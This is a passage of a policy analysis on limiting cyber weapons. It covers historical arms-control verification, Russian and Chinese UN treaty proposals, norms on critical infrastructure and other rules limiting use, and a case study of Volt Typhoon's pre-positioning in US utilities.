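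Coe and Vaynman mention that states can avoid having to distinguish military from civilian uses by banning both. The interwar powers could have outlawed all mechanised vehicles, but only by giving up cars and lorries. Defenders would object to a similar ban on hacking tools for the same reason they objected to the Wassenaar controls.

### The anti-satellite talks

The closest parallel to limiting cyber weapons is the attempt to ban weapons that destroy satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 but failed to agree each time, although they reached agreements on missiles in the same period.

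Satellites were once easy to classify. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information such as its orbit. In 1967 the superpowers had banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials expected their own intelligence to detect a serious violation.

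In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. One that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to use them for communications and surveying, so inspections would also have exposed more military and commercial information.

In 1978, President Carter's administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons, although its own officials expected verification to be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian vehicle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans also suspected that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on its satellites.

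The Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration rejected them. In its 1984 report to Congress, the administration gave both reasons in Vaynman and Volpe's theory: a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites, and letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft could "create an unacceptable risk" to secret information. In the last round of talks, American officials again stressed the need for inspections but would not accept the risks to their own secrets.

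The United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but their first talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. This is good evidence that the technology mattered, and not only the worsening relations between the two countries, though negotiators had been working on SALT II for years and on satellites for only about one. The evidence from the 1980s is weaker because the United States was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985, and a government that wants to keep a weapon has an incentive to blame verification for the lack of a treaty.

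Cyber weapons are harder to monitor than satellites in at least one respect, because nobody could compile a catalogue of exploits. The United States has kept a catalogue of objects in orbit since the first Soviet satellite, so its negotiators at least knew which spacecraft they wanted to inspect.

### How missiles became easier to tell apart

A technology's ratings can also change in favour of arms control. In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. Both countries used the same rockets to launch spacecraft and carry warheads. The first Soviet satellite and early American astronauts went up on modified missiles. To check that neither side was stockpiling missiles as space rockets, the American plan called for inspectors at missile and space-rocket factories and observers at every launch. The Soviet Union refused, and American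 officials privately doubted that the United States could accept the inspections either.

By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armies put them in hardened silos and later on trucks, and increasingly used solid fuel. Space rockets grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites after days of preparation. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told them apart. The first strategic arms agreements followed in 1972 and included no inspections.

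Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not tell the civilian programme from the military one. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a silo helps with verification only if the other side can photograph it. Politics had also changed since 1964, when the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a freeze because it was behind in missiles and expected to catch up.

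Cyber weapons are unlikely to become distinguishable from civilian technology the way missiles did. Missiles became distinctive as a by-product of what armies needed from them, whereas an attacker on a network benefits from using the same tools as everyone else. Even missiles may not stay distinctive. Iran has launched satellites from mobile launchers and tested solid-fuel rockets for its space programme, which makes its civilian launches look more like missile tests.

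### How well does the theory hold up?

Vaynman and Volpe rate most of their 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, but the data set is a weaker test than its size suggests. The two middle groups contain 22 of the episodes, and for these the theory predicts only that deals are possible within certain constraints, so both success and failure can fit. Vaynman and Volpe count both the missile freeze that failed in 1964 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had no inspections, as strong support. The theory makes sharper predictions about the other two groups, which contain two and five episodes.

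One of those five, motor vehicles, provides almost no evidence for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe report no attempt to limit ordinary cars and trucks, yet they count their absence from treaties as strong support. Elsewhere, they leave semiconductors and engines out of the data set partly because states had little reason to limit them, so including them would make the theory look better than it is. The same objection applies to ordinary cars and trucks.

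The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement, because researchers using the codebook weigh the attributes and settle on "high" or "low" without a formula. Chemicals and modern biotechnology receive identical scores: hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemicals in the group where deals are possible and biotechnology in the group where they are not. They justify this by noting that chemical companies came to accept inspections during the negotiations, while biotechnology companies opposed them. This comes close to using the outcome of the negotiations to choose the category that is supposed to predict it.

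The ratings for cyber weapons are easier to defend, but they may not explain the lack of a treaty. One specialist interviewed by Reinhold and colleagues suggested that governments may just want to keep their cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe try to isolate the effect of technology by holding politics constant, which is difficult with so few cases. They do not claim that technology determines whether states reach an agreement.

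Technology also explains little about when states reach agreements. The talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987, although the missiles were much the same. In her book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make agreement more likely, because other governments become less certain that it will cheat. But she expects hostile states to reach a deal in these circumstances only if it includes extensive monitoring. A change of leadership in Moscow or Beijing would not make cyber weapons easier to monitor.

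### What the theory implies for AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings, but governments would be reluctant to grant it. AI will be part of so many weapons and commercial products that even limited access to one could reveal secrets about others.

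This forecast relies on an analogy with a group of only five episodes. It also concerns limits on military uses of AI, so it is a weaker argument against a rule that would cover both civilian and military systems. Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers the same unfavourable ratings, but only in a quick illustration outside the main data set.

Like Futter and the Stimson Center, Vaynman and Volpe prefer limits on behaviour for technologies in this position. But they acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

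## What did Russia and China propose, and why did Western states object?

Russia has asked the United Nations for an agreement on information weapons since 1998, and China has co-sponsored its resolutions since 2006. Western governments have resisted a treaty throughout.

The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Western officials usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. Russian and Chinese officials speak of information security, which also covers what people read and watch. Giles (2012) explains in *Russia's Public Stance on Cyber Information Warfare* that Russia treats the spread of information that threatens society or the state as a security problem in its own right.

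### How information weapons came to include political content

The first Russian proposal was mainly about damage to systems. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998*, Sergei Lavrov (1998), then Russia's ambassador to the UN, forwarded a warning from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov. Ivanov thought an information weapon might be as destructive as a weapon of mass destruction. He described information wars as actions by one country to "damage the information resources and systems of another country" while protecting its own. This description fits Stuxnet but does not easily cover a propaganda broadcast.

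The draft resolution attached to the letter included a request for governments' views on whether they should ban the development, production or use of "particularly dangerous forms of information weapons". Such a ban would have been a capability-based limit, like the one on chemical weapons. But the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a milder text that November. According to a United Nations press release (1998), that text included a request for views on legal regimes to secure telecommunications systems and fight crime.

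Political content appeared in Russia's proposals a year later. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) reports that a list of threats Russia sent to the UN in 1999 included using information to undermine another state's political, economic and social system. These ideas made little progress at the UN but more in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that Russia and China founded with four Central Asian states in 2001.

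Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization signed an agreement on information security in 2009. One annex, the *List of Basic Terms in the Field of International Information Security*, defines information war to include "psychologically manipulating masses of the population" to destabilise a state. It defines information weapons as the technologies, tools and methods used in such a war. Another annex, the *List of Basic Types, Sources, and Features of Threats*, ranks the development of these weapons as the main threat and warns of a new arms race.

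In September 2011 Russia released a draft treaty, the *Convention on International Information Security*, with nearly the same definitions. It defines an information weapon as "information technology, means, and methods intended for use in information warfare", and it counts both damage to computer systems and mass psychological campaigns as information warfare. Stuxnet would count as a weapon under the draft, and so might a foreign news site set up to discredit a government. Because the definition depends on intent, it is hard to apply before someone uses the tool, a weakness Reinhold and Reuter found in other definitions based on purpose.

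The draft's list of threats includes disinformation that erodes "traditional cultural, moral, ethical, and aesthetic values". States that joined would have to refrain from hostile propaganda, and would have a "right and duty" to act against false messages they considered interference in a country's internal affairs.

The draft's requirements on arsenals are much weaker. Members would have to act to limit the spread of information weapons and the technology for making them. Each would decide its own military potential "on the basis of national procedures", though it would have to consider other states' security and not seek dominance over them. No article caps a state's arsenal or requires it to give anything up.

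### From the codes of conduct to a permanent UN forum

Russia and China also proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which they submitted to the UN with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document of International Code* (2011) presented it as a step towards consensus on rules for states. Governments that signed up would pledge not to "proliferate information weapons or related technologies", a term the code does not define. They would also cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment".

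Six members of the organisation submitted a revised code in January 2015 (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). The 2011 version had made online freedoms subject to national laws. The new one referred instead to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely ratified treaty, but quoted mainly the clause that lets governments restrict speech. Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, thought the sponsors made these changes to appeal to developing and middle-income countries rather than Western governments. These countries wanted the economic benefits of the internet but feared its risks. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had given them a new reason to listen by revealing the extent of American and allied surveillance.

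A UN expert group that met the same year "noted" the proposed code in its report but did not endorse it. The group instead agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which remain the main result of the UN talks.

Russia returned to the idea of a treaty in March 2023 with a nine-page outline, *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*. The outline no longer uses the term "information weapon", but its list of threats still includes information that harms a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". It would also prohibit unsubstantiated accusations of hacking and forbid manufacturers to withhold information about flaws in their products. The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as Russia's co-sponsors. It does not list China, although the outline cites Chinese submissions several times.

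The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023) described growing support for a binding treaty, but the votes on two rival resolutions in autumn 2022 were less clear. Valentin Weber, a German researcher, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention* that 112 states supported a Russian text on future talks, while 157 backed a French and Egyptian plan for a non-binding programme of action. Many states must have voted for both. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations complained that other states had forced a vote on the Russian text for "purely political reasons".

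These resolutions concerned what should follow the UN's working group on cybersecurity, which was open to all member states and ran until July 2025. In March 2024 the Russian Federation (2024) told the group that only a binding treaty could ensure that states used information technology peacefully. The group did not agree to one. RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026), by the American specialist James A. Lewis, reports that the group's final report reaffirmed the 11 norms and created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The forum meets annually and, like its predecessors, decides by consensus. It has one subgroup on threats, norms and law and another on helping states build their defences. Lewis sees no room for a new UN agreement on norms in the present political climate, and thinks a treaty is even less attainable than it was in 1998.

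### The objections and the replies

Western governments objected most persistently to control of speech. American officials saw the Russian proposals as an attempt to restrict "politically destabilizing speech", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in a history of the talks by Maurer (2011). Ronald Deibert, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told an interviewer that Russia worried more about protesters organising online, with American help, than about protecting the internet.

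China replies that each government may set internet policy to suit its national conditions, and that no country should use the internet to interfere in another's affairs. The sponsors of the 2015 code could also point out that the Covenant permits some restrictions on speech. McKune answers that these restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, that the sponsors' own censorship does not meet that standard, and that the code never mentions privacy. The 2023 outline mentions privacy but still allows national laws to restrict speech on grounds such as public order and morals.

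The objection is fair for every text quoted here from 2009 onwards. It is weaker for 1998, when Ivanov's description of information war covered only damage to information resources and systems. American and European officials already suspected that a treaty would become a censorship tool, and Russia's list of threats in 1999 gave them grounds. But they could have tested Russia's intentions by offering to negotiate on Ivanov's narrower definition.

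Western governments also maintain that existing international law covers cyber operations. Russia and China accepted in a 2013 expert report that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. Grigsby points out that the 2015 code quotes the report's statement that states could develop additional norms, but leaves out its statement that existing law applies. By 2023, Weber writes, countries including Sweden, South Korea, Colombia and the United States held that the law had no gaps and needed only clarification.

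Russia replies that information technology has features the old rules do not cover. Russia and China have also resisted direct references to the laws of war in UN texts, arguing that they would make cyber conflict seem legitimate. That position is hard to reconcile with Russia's own 2011 draft treaty, which applied humanitarian law to the means of "information warfare".

The Western argument is stronger on the use of cyber weapons than on their possession. The Charter restricts the use of force with any weapon, but it does not limit which weapons a state may hold. The Geneva Protocol similarly banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. Existing law is therefore enough only for governments that want no limit on cyber weapons themselves.

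Many critics doubt that the sponsors mean what they propose. NK News described the backers of the 2023 outline as "better known for instigating cyberattacks than stopping them". Weber calls Russia's demand for non-interference pure hypocrisy, given its cyber operations against Ukraine. According to McKune, China has often cited its sponsorship of the code as evidence of good behaviour when other governments accuse it of hacking. American officials also worried that Russia and China could sign a treaty and then work through criminals or other proxies.

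Russia replies that its accusers should produce evidence. Russia and China can also point to American conduct. Stuxnet damaged another country's industrial equipment in peacetime, and Snowden's documents showed spying on a vast scale. Hypocrisy is a weak reason to refuse a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both building missiles when they negotiated limits on them. But a history of cyber attacks is a good reason to insist on verification.

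Experts on both sides also pointed to self-interest. Three Russian defence ministry experts, Komov, Korotkov and Dylevski, argued in 2007 that the United States resisted limits because it led the field. Many Western observers make a similar argument about Russia. Lewis writes that Russia originally aimed to hold back American development of a technology in which Russia was far behind. Both accounts can be true, because an equal limit would restrict the leader more.

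*A Cyber Treaty with Russia* (Papp, 2019) suggests that Russia's successes in information warfare may since have made it less eager to negotiate. Lewis thinks no major power is now willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. He adds that some Western governments were comfortable with the deadlock because it left them free to act.

### What the texts provide for checking compliance

None of the proposals contains a workable verification system. The 1998 draft resolution suggested an international centre to watch for threats to networks, but gave it no role in checking whether states kept a ban. Under the *Convention on International Information Security*, members would exchange national security concepts and information about crises, and consult each other about worrying activities. These are confidence-building measures. The draft convention requires no declarations of weapons, provides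 for no inspections and creates no body to hear complaints. The 2011 code contains only a promise to settle disputes peacefully.

The 2023 outline goes further by calling for a mechanism under UN auspices to verify that states carry out the treaty. Its examples are permanent bodies open to all members and regular review conferences. Governments can discuss compliance at such meetings, but someone has to supply the evidence. The chemical weapons treaty also has conferences, but its inspectors do the checking. The outline leaves all the details to future negotiations.

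The outline also contains a rule that could make compliance harder to check. States could not make unsubstantiated accusations of hacking, particularly to justify sanctions, or blame a government merely because an attack came from its territory. These protections are reasonable on their own, and the 2015 expert report had already called for governments to substantiate such accusations. But the outline does not define sufficient evidence or name anyone to judge it. A government caught breaking the rules could reject any accusation as unsubstantiated, and its accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence to respond. Weber argues that attribution is each state's own decision and one of the few ways to hold attackers to account.

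Not all Russian specialists share their government's optimism. In a paper for a Moscow research institute, Romashkina (2023) doubted that arms control could extend to cyber weapons and thought that specific agreements between states were unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

### Was verification the real obstacle?

The United States did raise the practical difficulties. In a published reply to the UN Secretary-General in June 2011, it said that disruptive software tools, unlike traditional weapons, are "stealthy and cannot be seen", and that attackers can route them through many countries and hide who sponsored them. These statements were accurate, and any negotiator who took up the Russian proposals would have faced the problems of counting and inspecting exploits.

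The voting record suggests that the United States had other reasons as well. It voted against Russia's annual resolution from 2005 to 2008, and in 2005 it was the only country to do so. Papp cites a count of 178 to 1 for the 2008 vote. These resolutions only invited governments to give their views and continue discussions, so they contained no weapons limits to verify. The United States became a co-sponsor in 2010, after Russia had stopped seeking agreed definitions, a possible first step towards a treaty. Relations between Washington and the UN were also unusually bad in 2005, which may account for part of the hostility.

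Richard Clarke, who worked on cybersecurity in the Clinton White House, later admitted that he had turned down the original Russian proposal. By 2010 he thought the United States should consider whether an agreement could benefit it. The first UN expert group, with members from 15 countries, failed to agree on a report in 2005. A. A. Streltsov, a Russian delegate, recalled that the main obstacle was disagreement over whether existing law was enough, and he did not mention verification in his explanation.

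Western governments were willing to accept some commitments without verification. In its 2011 reply to the UN, Germany asked for "politically binding norms" on how states behave, to be signed by as many countries as possible. Four years later, Western experts accepted the 11 norms, which had no agreed method of verification either. Voluntary norms carry less risk than a treaty because a government that finds its rivals cheating can stop following the norms without breaking the law. Accepting unverified norms while refusing an unverified treaty is therefore consistent, but it does not show how hard Western governments would have looked for a way to verify a treaty.

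UN members have agreed on a binding convention against cybercrime even though Russia proposed it. But that convention targets criminals, while an arms treaty would restrict the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the governments that sign it.

Verification was therefore a real obstacle to limiting cyber weapons, but it probably wasn't why these proposals failed. The talks broke down earlier, over whether to have a treaty at all and what it should cover. Russia never offered a cap on its own arsenal or a way for others to check one, and the United States never said what checks would have satisfied it. Even if the two countries had agreed to cover only malicious code, they would still have had to solve the verification problem. Lewis considers an international inspectorate for cyber weapons technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

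Papp, who favours a treaty between the United States and Russia, does not expect either country to open its cyber or signals intelligence facilities to inspectors. He notes that inspections of Soviet missile plants also seemed impossible before they happened, and that American inspectors later skied around the factory at Votkinsk, looking for gaps in the fence big enough for a missile. For a cyber treaty, though, he suggests that investigators take apart malware, trace internet addresses and obtain records from service providers. These methods produce evidence about attacks, but would reveal little about the weapons either side had not yet used.

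## Can states limit what is done with cyber tools rather than who has them?

The investigations that Papp suggests can start only after an attack has left traces, so they suit a rule about attacks better than a rule about arsenals. A government can hide an exploit on a laptop for years, but if it uses the exploit to shut down a power grid, millions of people will notice. The model for a rule about attacks is the Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas.

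A rule on use avoids many of the difficulties of the 100-exploit treaty. Negotiators do not have to define a cyber weapon, because the rule covers the harm regardless of which tool caused it. Security firms can keep their exploits, and no inspector has to enter a rival's networks. The Stimson Center lists other ideas from older arms control that work similarly, such as promises not to strike first and zones that all sides leave out of a conflict.

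Checking for violations after they happen is more tolerable for cyber weapons than for nuclear weapons. A single nuclear strike could destroy a city, so waiting for a violation would be reckless. Most cyber attacks do far less damage, and the victim can usually still respond months later, once it has worked out who was responsible. Checking afterwards still does not help the people an attack has already harmed.

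The victim still has to notice the breach. It must also distinguish the breach from espionage, which most governments practise and few would agree to give up. It then has to convince other governments without revealing its own secrets, such as how it monitors its networks or where they are weak. The main proposals differ a good deal on these three points.

### Critical infrastructure

The most widely accepted rule is one of the UN's 11 voluntary norms of 2015. It says that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs the infrastructure's services to the public. Critical infrastructure means systems a society depends on, such as power grids and hospitals. In wartime, the laws of war also apply.

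A 2021 United Nations expert report clarifies that, under the norm, each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The report gives health care, energy, water, education, financial services and elections as examples, but adds that leaving a sector out does not condone attacks on it. Letting states decide made the norm easier to accept, but an attacker may not know in advance what its victim considers critical, and a victim could broaden its definition after an attack.

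The wording leaves two larger gaps. The norm covers only activity that already violates international law, and governments disagree about what the law forbids in cyberspace. It also doesn't cover a break-in that leaves the system running normally, because it applies only to damage and disruption.

The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the norm but also records governments' "serious concern" about the increase in malicious activity affecting critical infrastructure, so the norm has not stopped such activity. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, counts more than 800 statements on norms over the group's 11 sessions. Governments proposed dozens of new norms but agreed on none. Some, including Canada, Germany and the United States, argued that the real problem was poor compliance with the existing norms.

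The United States tried a more direct approach in June 2021, when President Biden met President Putin in Geneva. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be "off limits to attack", by cyber or any other means, according to *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (White House, 2021). VOA (2021), the American state broadcaster, reported that the sectors came from a 2013 presidential directive. They included energy, health, financial services, chemicals and communications.

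The list was an American demand, and Putin did not agree to it. The two presidents agreed only that experts would work out what was off limits and follow up on particular attacks. Biden said that the United States would respond "with cyber" if Russia broke the rules. When asked whether he trusted Putin, he said the matter was one of "self-interest and verification of self-interest", but he did not explain how anyone would verify it. He expected to know within six months to a year whether the arrangement was working. Eight months later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the talks ended.

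The list was also very broad. The directive's 16 sectors include government buildings, commercial premises and defence contractors, so few serious cyber attacks on the United States would fall outside them. An article in Lawfare suggested that the experts would make more progress if they started with a narrower problem. Nye (2021), an American political scientist, suggested that the two governments could also avoid arguments over definitions if each announced separately what it would refrain from doing and they consulted regularly. Each could then compare the other's conduct with its statement, although either government could change its own statement.

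### Banks, the internet and nuclear command

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed a much narrower rule in 2017. States would promise not to tamper with financial institutions' data and algorithms, wherever these are stored. A government could still read a foreign bank's records but not alter them. Finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, warned that year that malicious use of information technology could endanger financial stability. They did not adopt Carnegie's rule, which remains a proposal.

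Banks are well placed to notice altered records because the other party to a transaction keeps its own. In 2016 thieves hacked Bangladesh's central bank and sent false orders to transfer almost $1 billion from its account in New York. Their software hid the orders from the bank's staff but could not change the receiving banks' records, and the theft came to light within days. The thieves got about $81 million. Small changes to a trading algorithm might go unnoticed for much longer. A central bank that found tampering might also prefer to keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could frighten depositors.

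In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of former officials and specialists, proposed that neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of what it called the public core of the internet. The public core consists of the main cables and the systems that direct traffic between networks, turn website names into numerical addresses and certify identities. The UN's 2021 report includes similar infrastructure among its examples of what states may treat as critical. Kastelic names India, the Netherlands and Canada among the countries that later raised the public core at the UN, but it still has no norm of its own.

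Much of the core can be observed publicly, because networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and researchers in many countries record the announcements. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally diverted the site's traffic from around the world. Engineers abroad traced the problem to the company within hours. The episode suggests that diversions can be detected quickly, but that motive is harder to establish, since a deliberate attack could have looked the same. Spies also divert traffic to read it, but most of that spying would fall outside the rule, which covers only substantial damage.

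A third group of proposals would protect nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders receive warnings of attack and send launch orders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in 2014 for an agreement not to intrude into them. A government that found an intruder there could not tell whether the intruder meant to read messages or block a launch order. In a crisis, the government might fear losing control of its weapons and feel pressure to use them first. Unlike the rules on banks and the public core, this agreement would forbid spying as well as sabotage, so the victim would not have to work out the intruder's purpose to know that the agreement had been broken.

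Compliance with the rule would still be very hard to check. A careful intruder might never be found, and a government that did find one would be unlikely to publish the details, because they would show rivals a weakness in its deterrent. The nuclear powers have not agreed to the rule, and its supporters rely mainly on their shared interest in keeping it.

### Bans on particular effects

States could also ban certain kinds of harm, most obviously physical destruction, whatever the target. The *Tallinn Manual*, a NATO-sponsored study of how international law applies to cyber conflict, classifies a cyber operation that causes significant injury, death or physical damage as a use of force. The UN Charter already prohibits most uses of force between states, so a ban on physical destruction would mainly clarify existing law. The manual records no agreement on severe harm that is not physical. Erasing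 a country's land registry or stock exchange records, for example, might cost it more than a damaged turbine.

A state may also see physical damage without recognizing it as the result of a cyberattack. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway, so Iran could see broken machines without knowing that anyone had attacked them. To prove the sabotage to other governments, it would have had to share records from one of its most sensitive sites.

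A ban on code that spreads out of control would be easier to apply. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. No government could have kept the attack secret, because hundreds of victims had copies of the code and security firms in several countries began analyzing it the same day.

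States would need to draft a ban on self-spreading code carefully. A ban on all such code would cover Stuxnet, which spread far beyond the one plant it was built to damage, and worms that spread widely in order to spy. A narrower ban, on such code only when it does damage indiscriminately, would cover NotPetya but leave worms that only spy to other rules. No agreement between states contains either ban as a separate rule.

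### Volt Typhoon and the problem of pre-positioning

Most of these rules apply only after someone has done harm, but attackers usually prepare much earlier. One form of preparation is pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime so that it can be disrupted later. The best-known case involves Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group it believes works for the Chinese state.

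Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* (2023) described a hacking group that typically focused on espionage. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt water, energy, transport and communications (CISA, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024).

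The hackers began by studying an organisation's network and staff. They got in through flaws in equipment connected to the internet, such as routers and firewalls, then looked for an administrator's password. With that they copied the database of all users' scrambled passwords. They probably cracked these on their own machines, then came back through ordinary accounts. They used tools already installed on the victim's computers, so there was little malware for defenders to find, and they deleted log entries that might have exposed them. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

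A spy could have done all of this, so the agencies based their conclusion on three further observations. First, some of the victims were small organisations that mattered because they served larger ones or key locations. Second, once inside, the hackers did little except explore and collect fresh passwords. At one victim, they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. Third, they moved towards control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as pumps and switches. They tried manufacturers' default passwords on some of these systems, and in one confirmed case they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

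This is a reasonable case for sabotage, but the agencies inferred that purpose from the group's behaviour and did not catch it damaging anything. China denies any involvement. Ferazza and Mersinas compared Volt Typhoon with two other Chinese groups that targeted the shipping industry between 2015 and 2025, and described the operations of all three as "espionage-forward". Their finding is compatible with the American one, since a map of a port's computer systems is useful to both spies and saboteurs, but it shows that specialists can emphasise different purposes when studying the same group.

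In 2024 the agencies treated the lack of data theft as a sign that the hackers were not ordinary spies, but that clue has since become harder to interpret. Dragos (2026), a company that protects industrial systems, found attackers moving from reconnaissance towards disruption. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports the firm's finding that during 2025 this group was taking sensor and operating data from equipment linked to control systems. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* describes a similar theft at a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where intruders wanted operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Copying documents is ordinary espionage, but these documents are useful mainly to someone planning an attack. American analysts have therefore seen preparation for sabotage both when the hackers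 took almost nothing and when they took a good deal. They may be right both times, but if a rule depended on this kind of evidence, states could easily dispute whether it had been broken.

Contrasting Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, raises the same difficulty. Salt Typhoon's hackers broke into American telephone companies. War on the Rocks compares the operation to earlier intelligence breaches, such as the 2015 theft of millions of US government personnel records, and treats Volt Typhoon as an entirely different kind of breach. But telephone networks are critical infrastructure too, and an intruder who can listen to calls may be able to interrupt them.

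International law does little to settle the matter. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2016 speech that remote operations on computers in another country were not automatically unlawful, particularly if they had little or no effect there (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). By that standard, the United States would struggle to show that Volt Typhoon had broken the UN norm, which forbids only unlawful activity that damages or impairs infrastructure. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force, and *Cyber-rattling* (Skingsley 2024) examines whether pre-positioning could count as one. But a threat normally has to be communicated, whereas pre-positioning works best when nobody knows about it. *Handling Cyberspace's State of Intermediacy through Existing International Law* proposes that only gathering information should count as espionage. That would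 help against an intruder who had planted destructive code, but not against one who had only collected passwords.

States can therefore verify a ban on effects only after the harm is done. Whether Volt Typhoon's hackers were spies or saboteurs, they would break such a ban only when they switched something off.

States could instead ban the intrusion itself, as the nuclear proposal does. China came close to suggesting this in a 2021 paper for the UN working group, reproduced by Kastelic, which called on states to oppose the theft of important data from other countries' critical infrastructure. That would cover much of what Dragos says Volt Typhoon was doing in 2025. But telephone companies and defence contractors are among the most valuable targets for any intelligence service, and few governments would give them up. A ban would also make it harder to respond by cyber means, as Biden promised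 to do. Access can take months or years to obtain, so a government that wants to be able to retaliate quickly has a reason to pre-position too.

A ban limited to the control systems of civilian utilities would require intelligence services to give up less, because those systems hold few secrets. Any intrusion into them would breach the ban, whatever its purpose. But intrusions would still be hard to find. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told reporters that some sites compromised by Volt Typhoon in the United States and allied countries are ones "we will never find". The largest electricity companies can look for such intruders, but he doubts that many water utilities ever will. Dragos also reports that a separate group breaks into utilities and hands its access to Volt Typhoon, so the hackers a utility catches may not be the ones who would carry out an attack.

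### Which rules are easiest to check?

The table scores each rule on the three tests. It leaves aside whether the victim could identify the culprit, which is a separate problem.

| Rule | Would the victim notice a breach? | Could it tell the breach from permitted espionage? | Could it show the breach without exposing its own secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage to critical infrastructure (UN norm, 16 sectors) | Usually, once services fail | Yes after the damage, no before it | Often, though details may reveal weaknesses |
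| No manipulation of financial data | Usually, unless the changes are small and slow | Yes, if records have changed | Partly, since bank data is confidential |
| No substantial damage to the internet's public core | Yes, and so would others | Mostly, though spies also divert traffic | Yes, much of the evidence is public |
| No intrusion into nuclear command systems | Often not | No need, because the rule bans both | No |
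| No physical destruction | The damage yes, the cause not always | Yes, once the cause is known | Depends on the site |
| No indiscriminately destructive code that spreads by itself | Yes, within hours or days | Yes | Yes, many victims hold copies |
| No pre-positioning for sabotage | Often not, sometimes for years | Rarely | Partly, but publishing shows intruders how to hide better |

The rules on the public core of the internet and on self-spreading destructive code would be the easiest to verify. A breach of either would affect many countries and companies at once, so other states would not have to rely on one government's account. Network operators and security firms outside the dispute could publish their findings, and the victim would not have to reveal its own defences. The rule on financial data would be the next easiest, because banks keep independent records of the same transactions,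 although they may be reluctant to show them.

Most governments also have some reason to keep these rules without an agreement. A state that disrupts the internet's core may disrupt its own economy, and NotPetya hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. An attack on a rival's power grid is much easier to confine, so self-interest does less to prevent it. The victim would notice the blackout and could probably show what caused it, but the rule would not have helped it see the attack coming.

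## Can attribution replace inspection?

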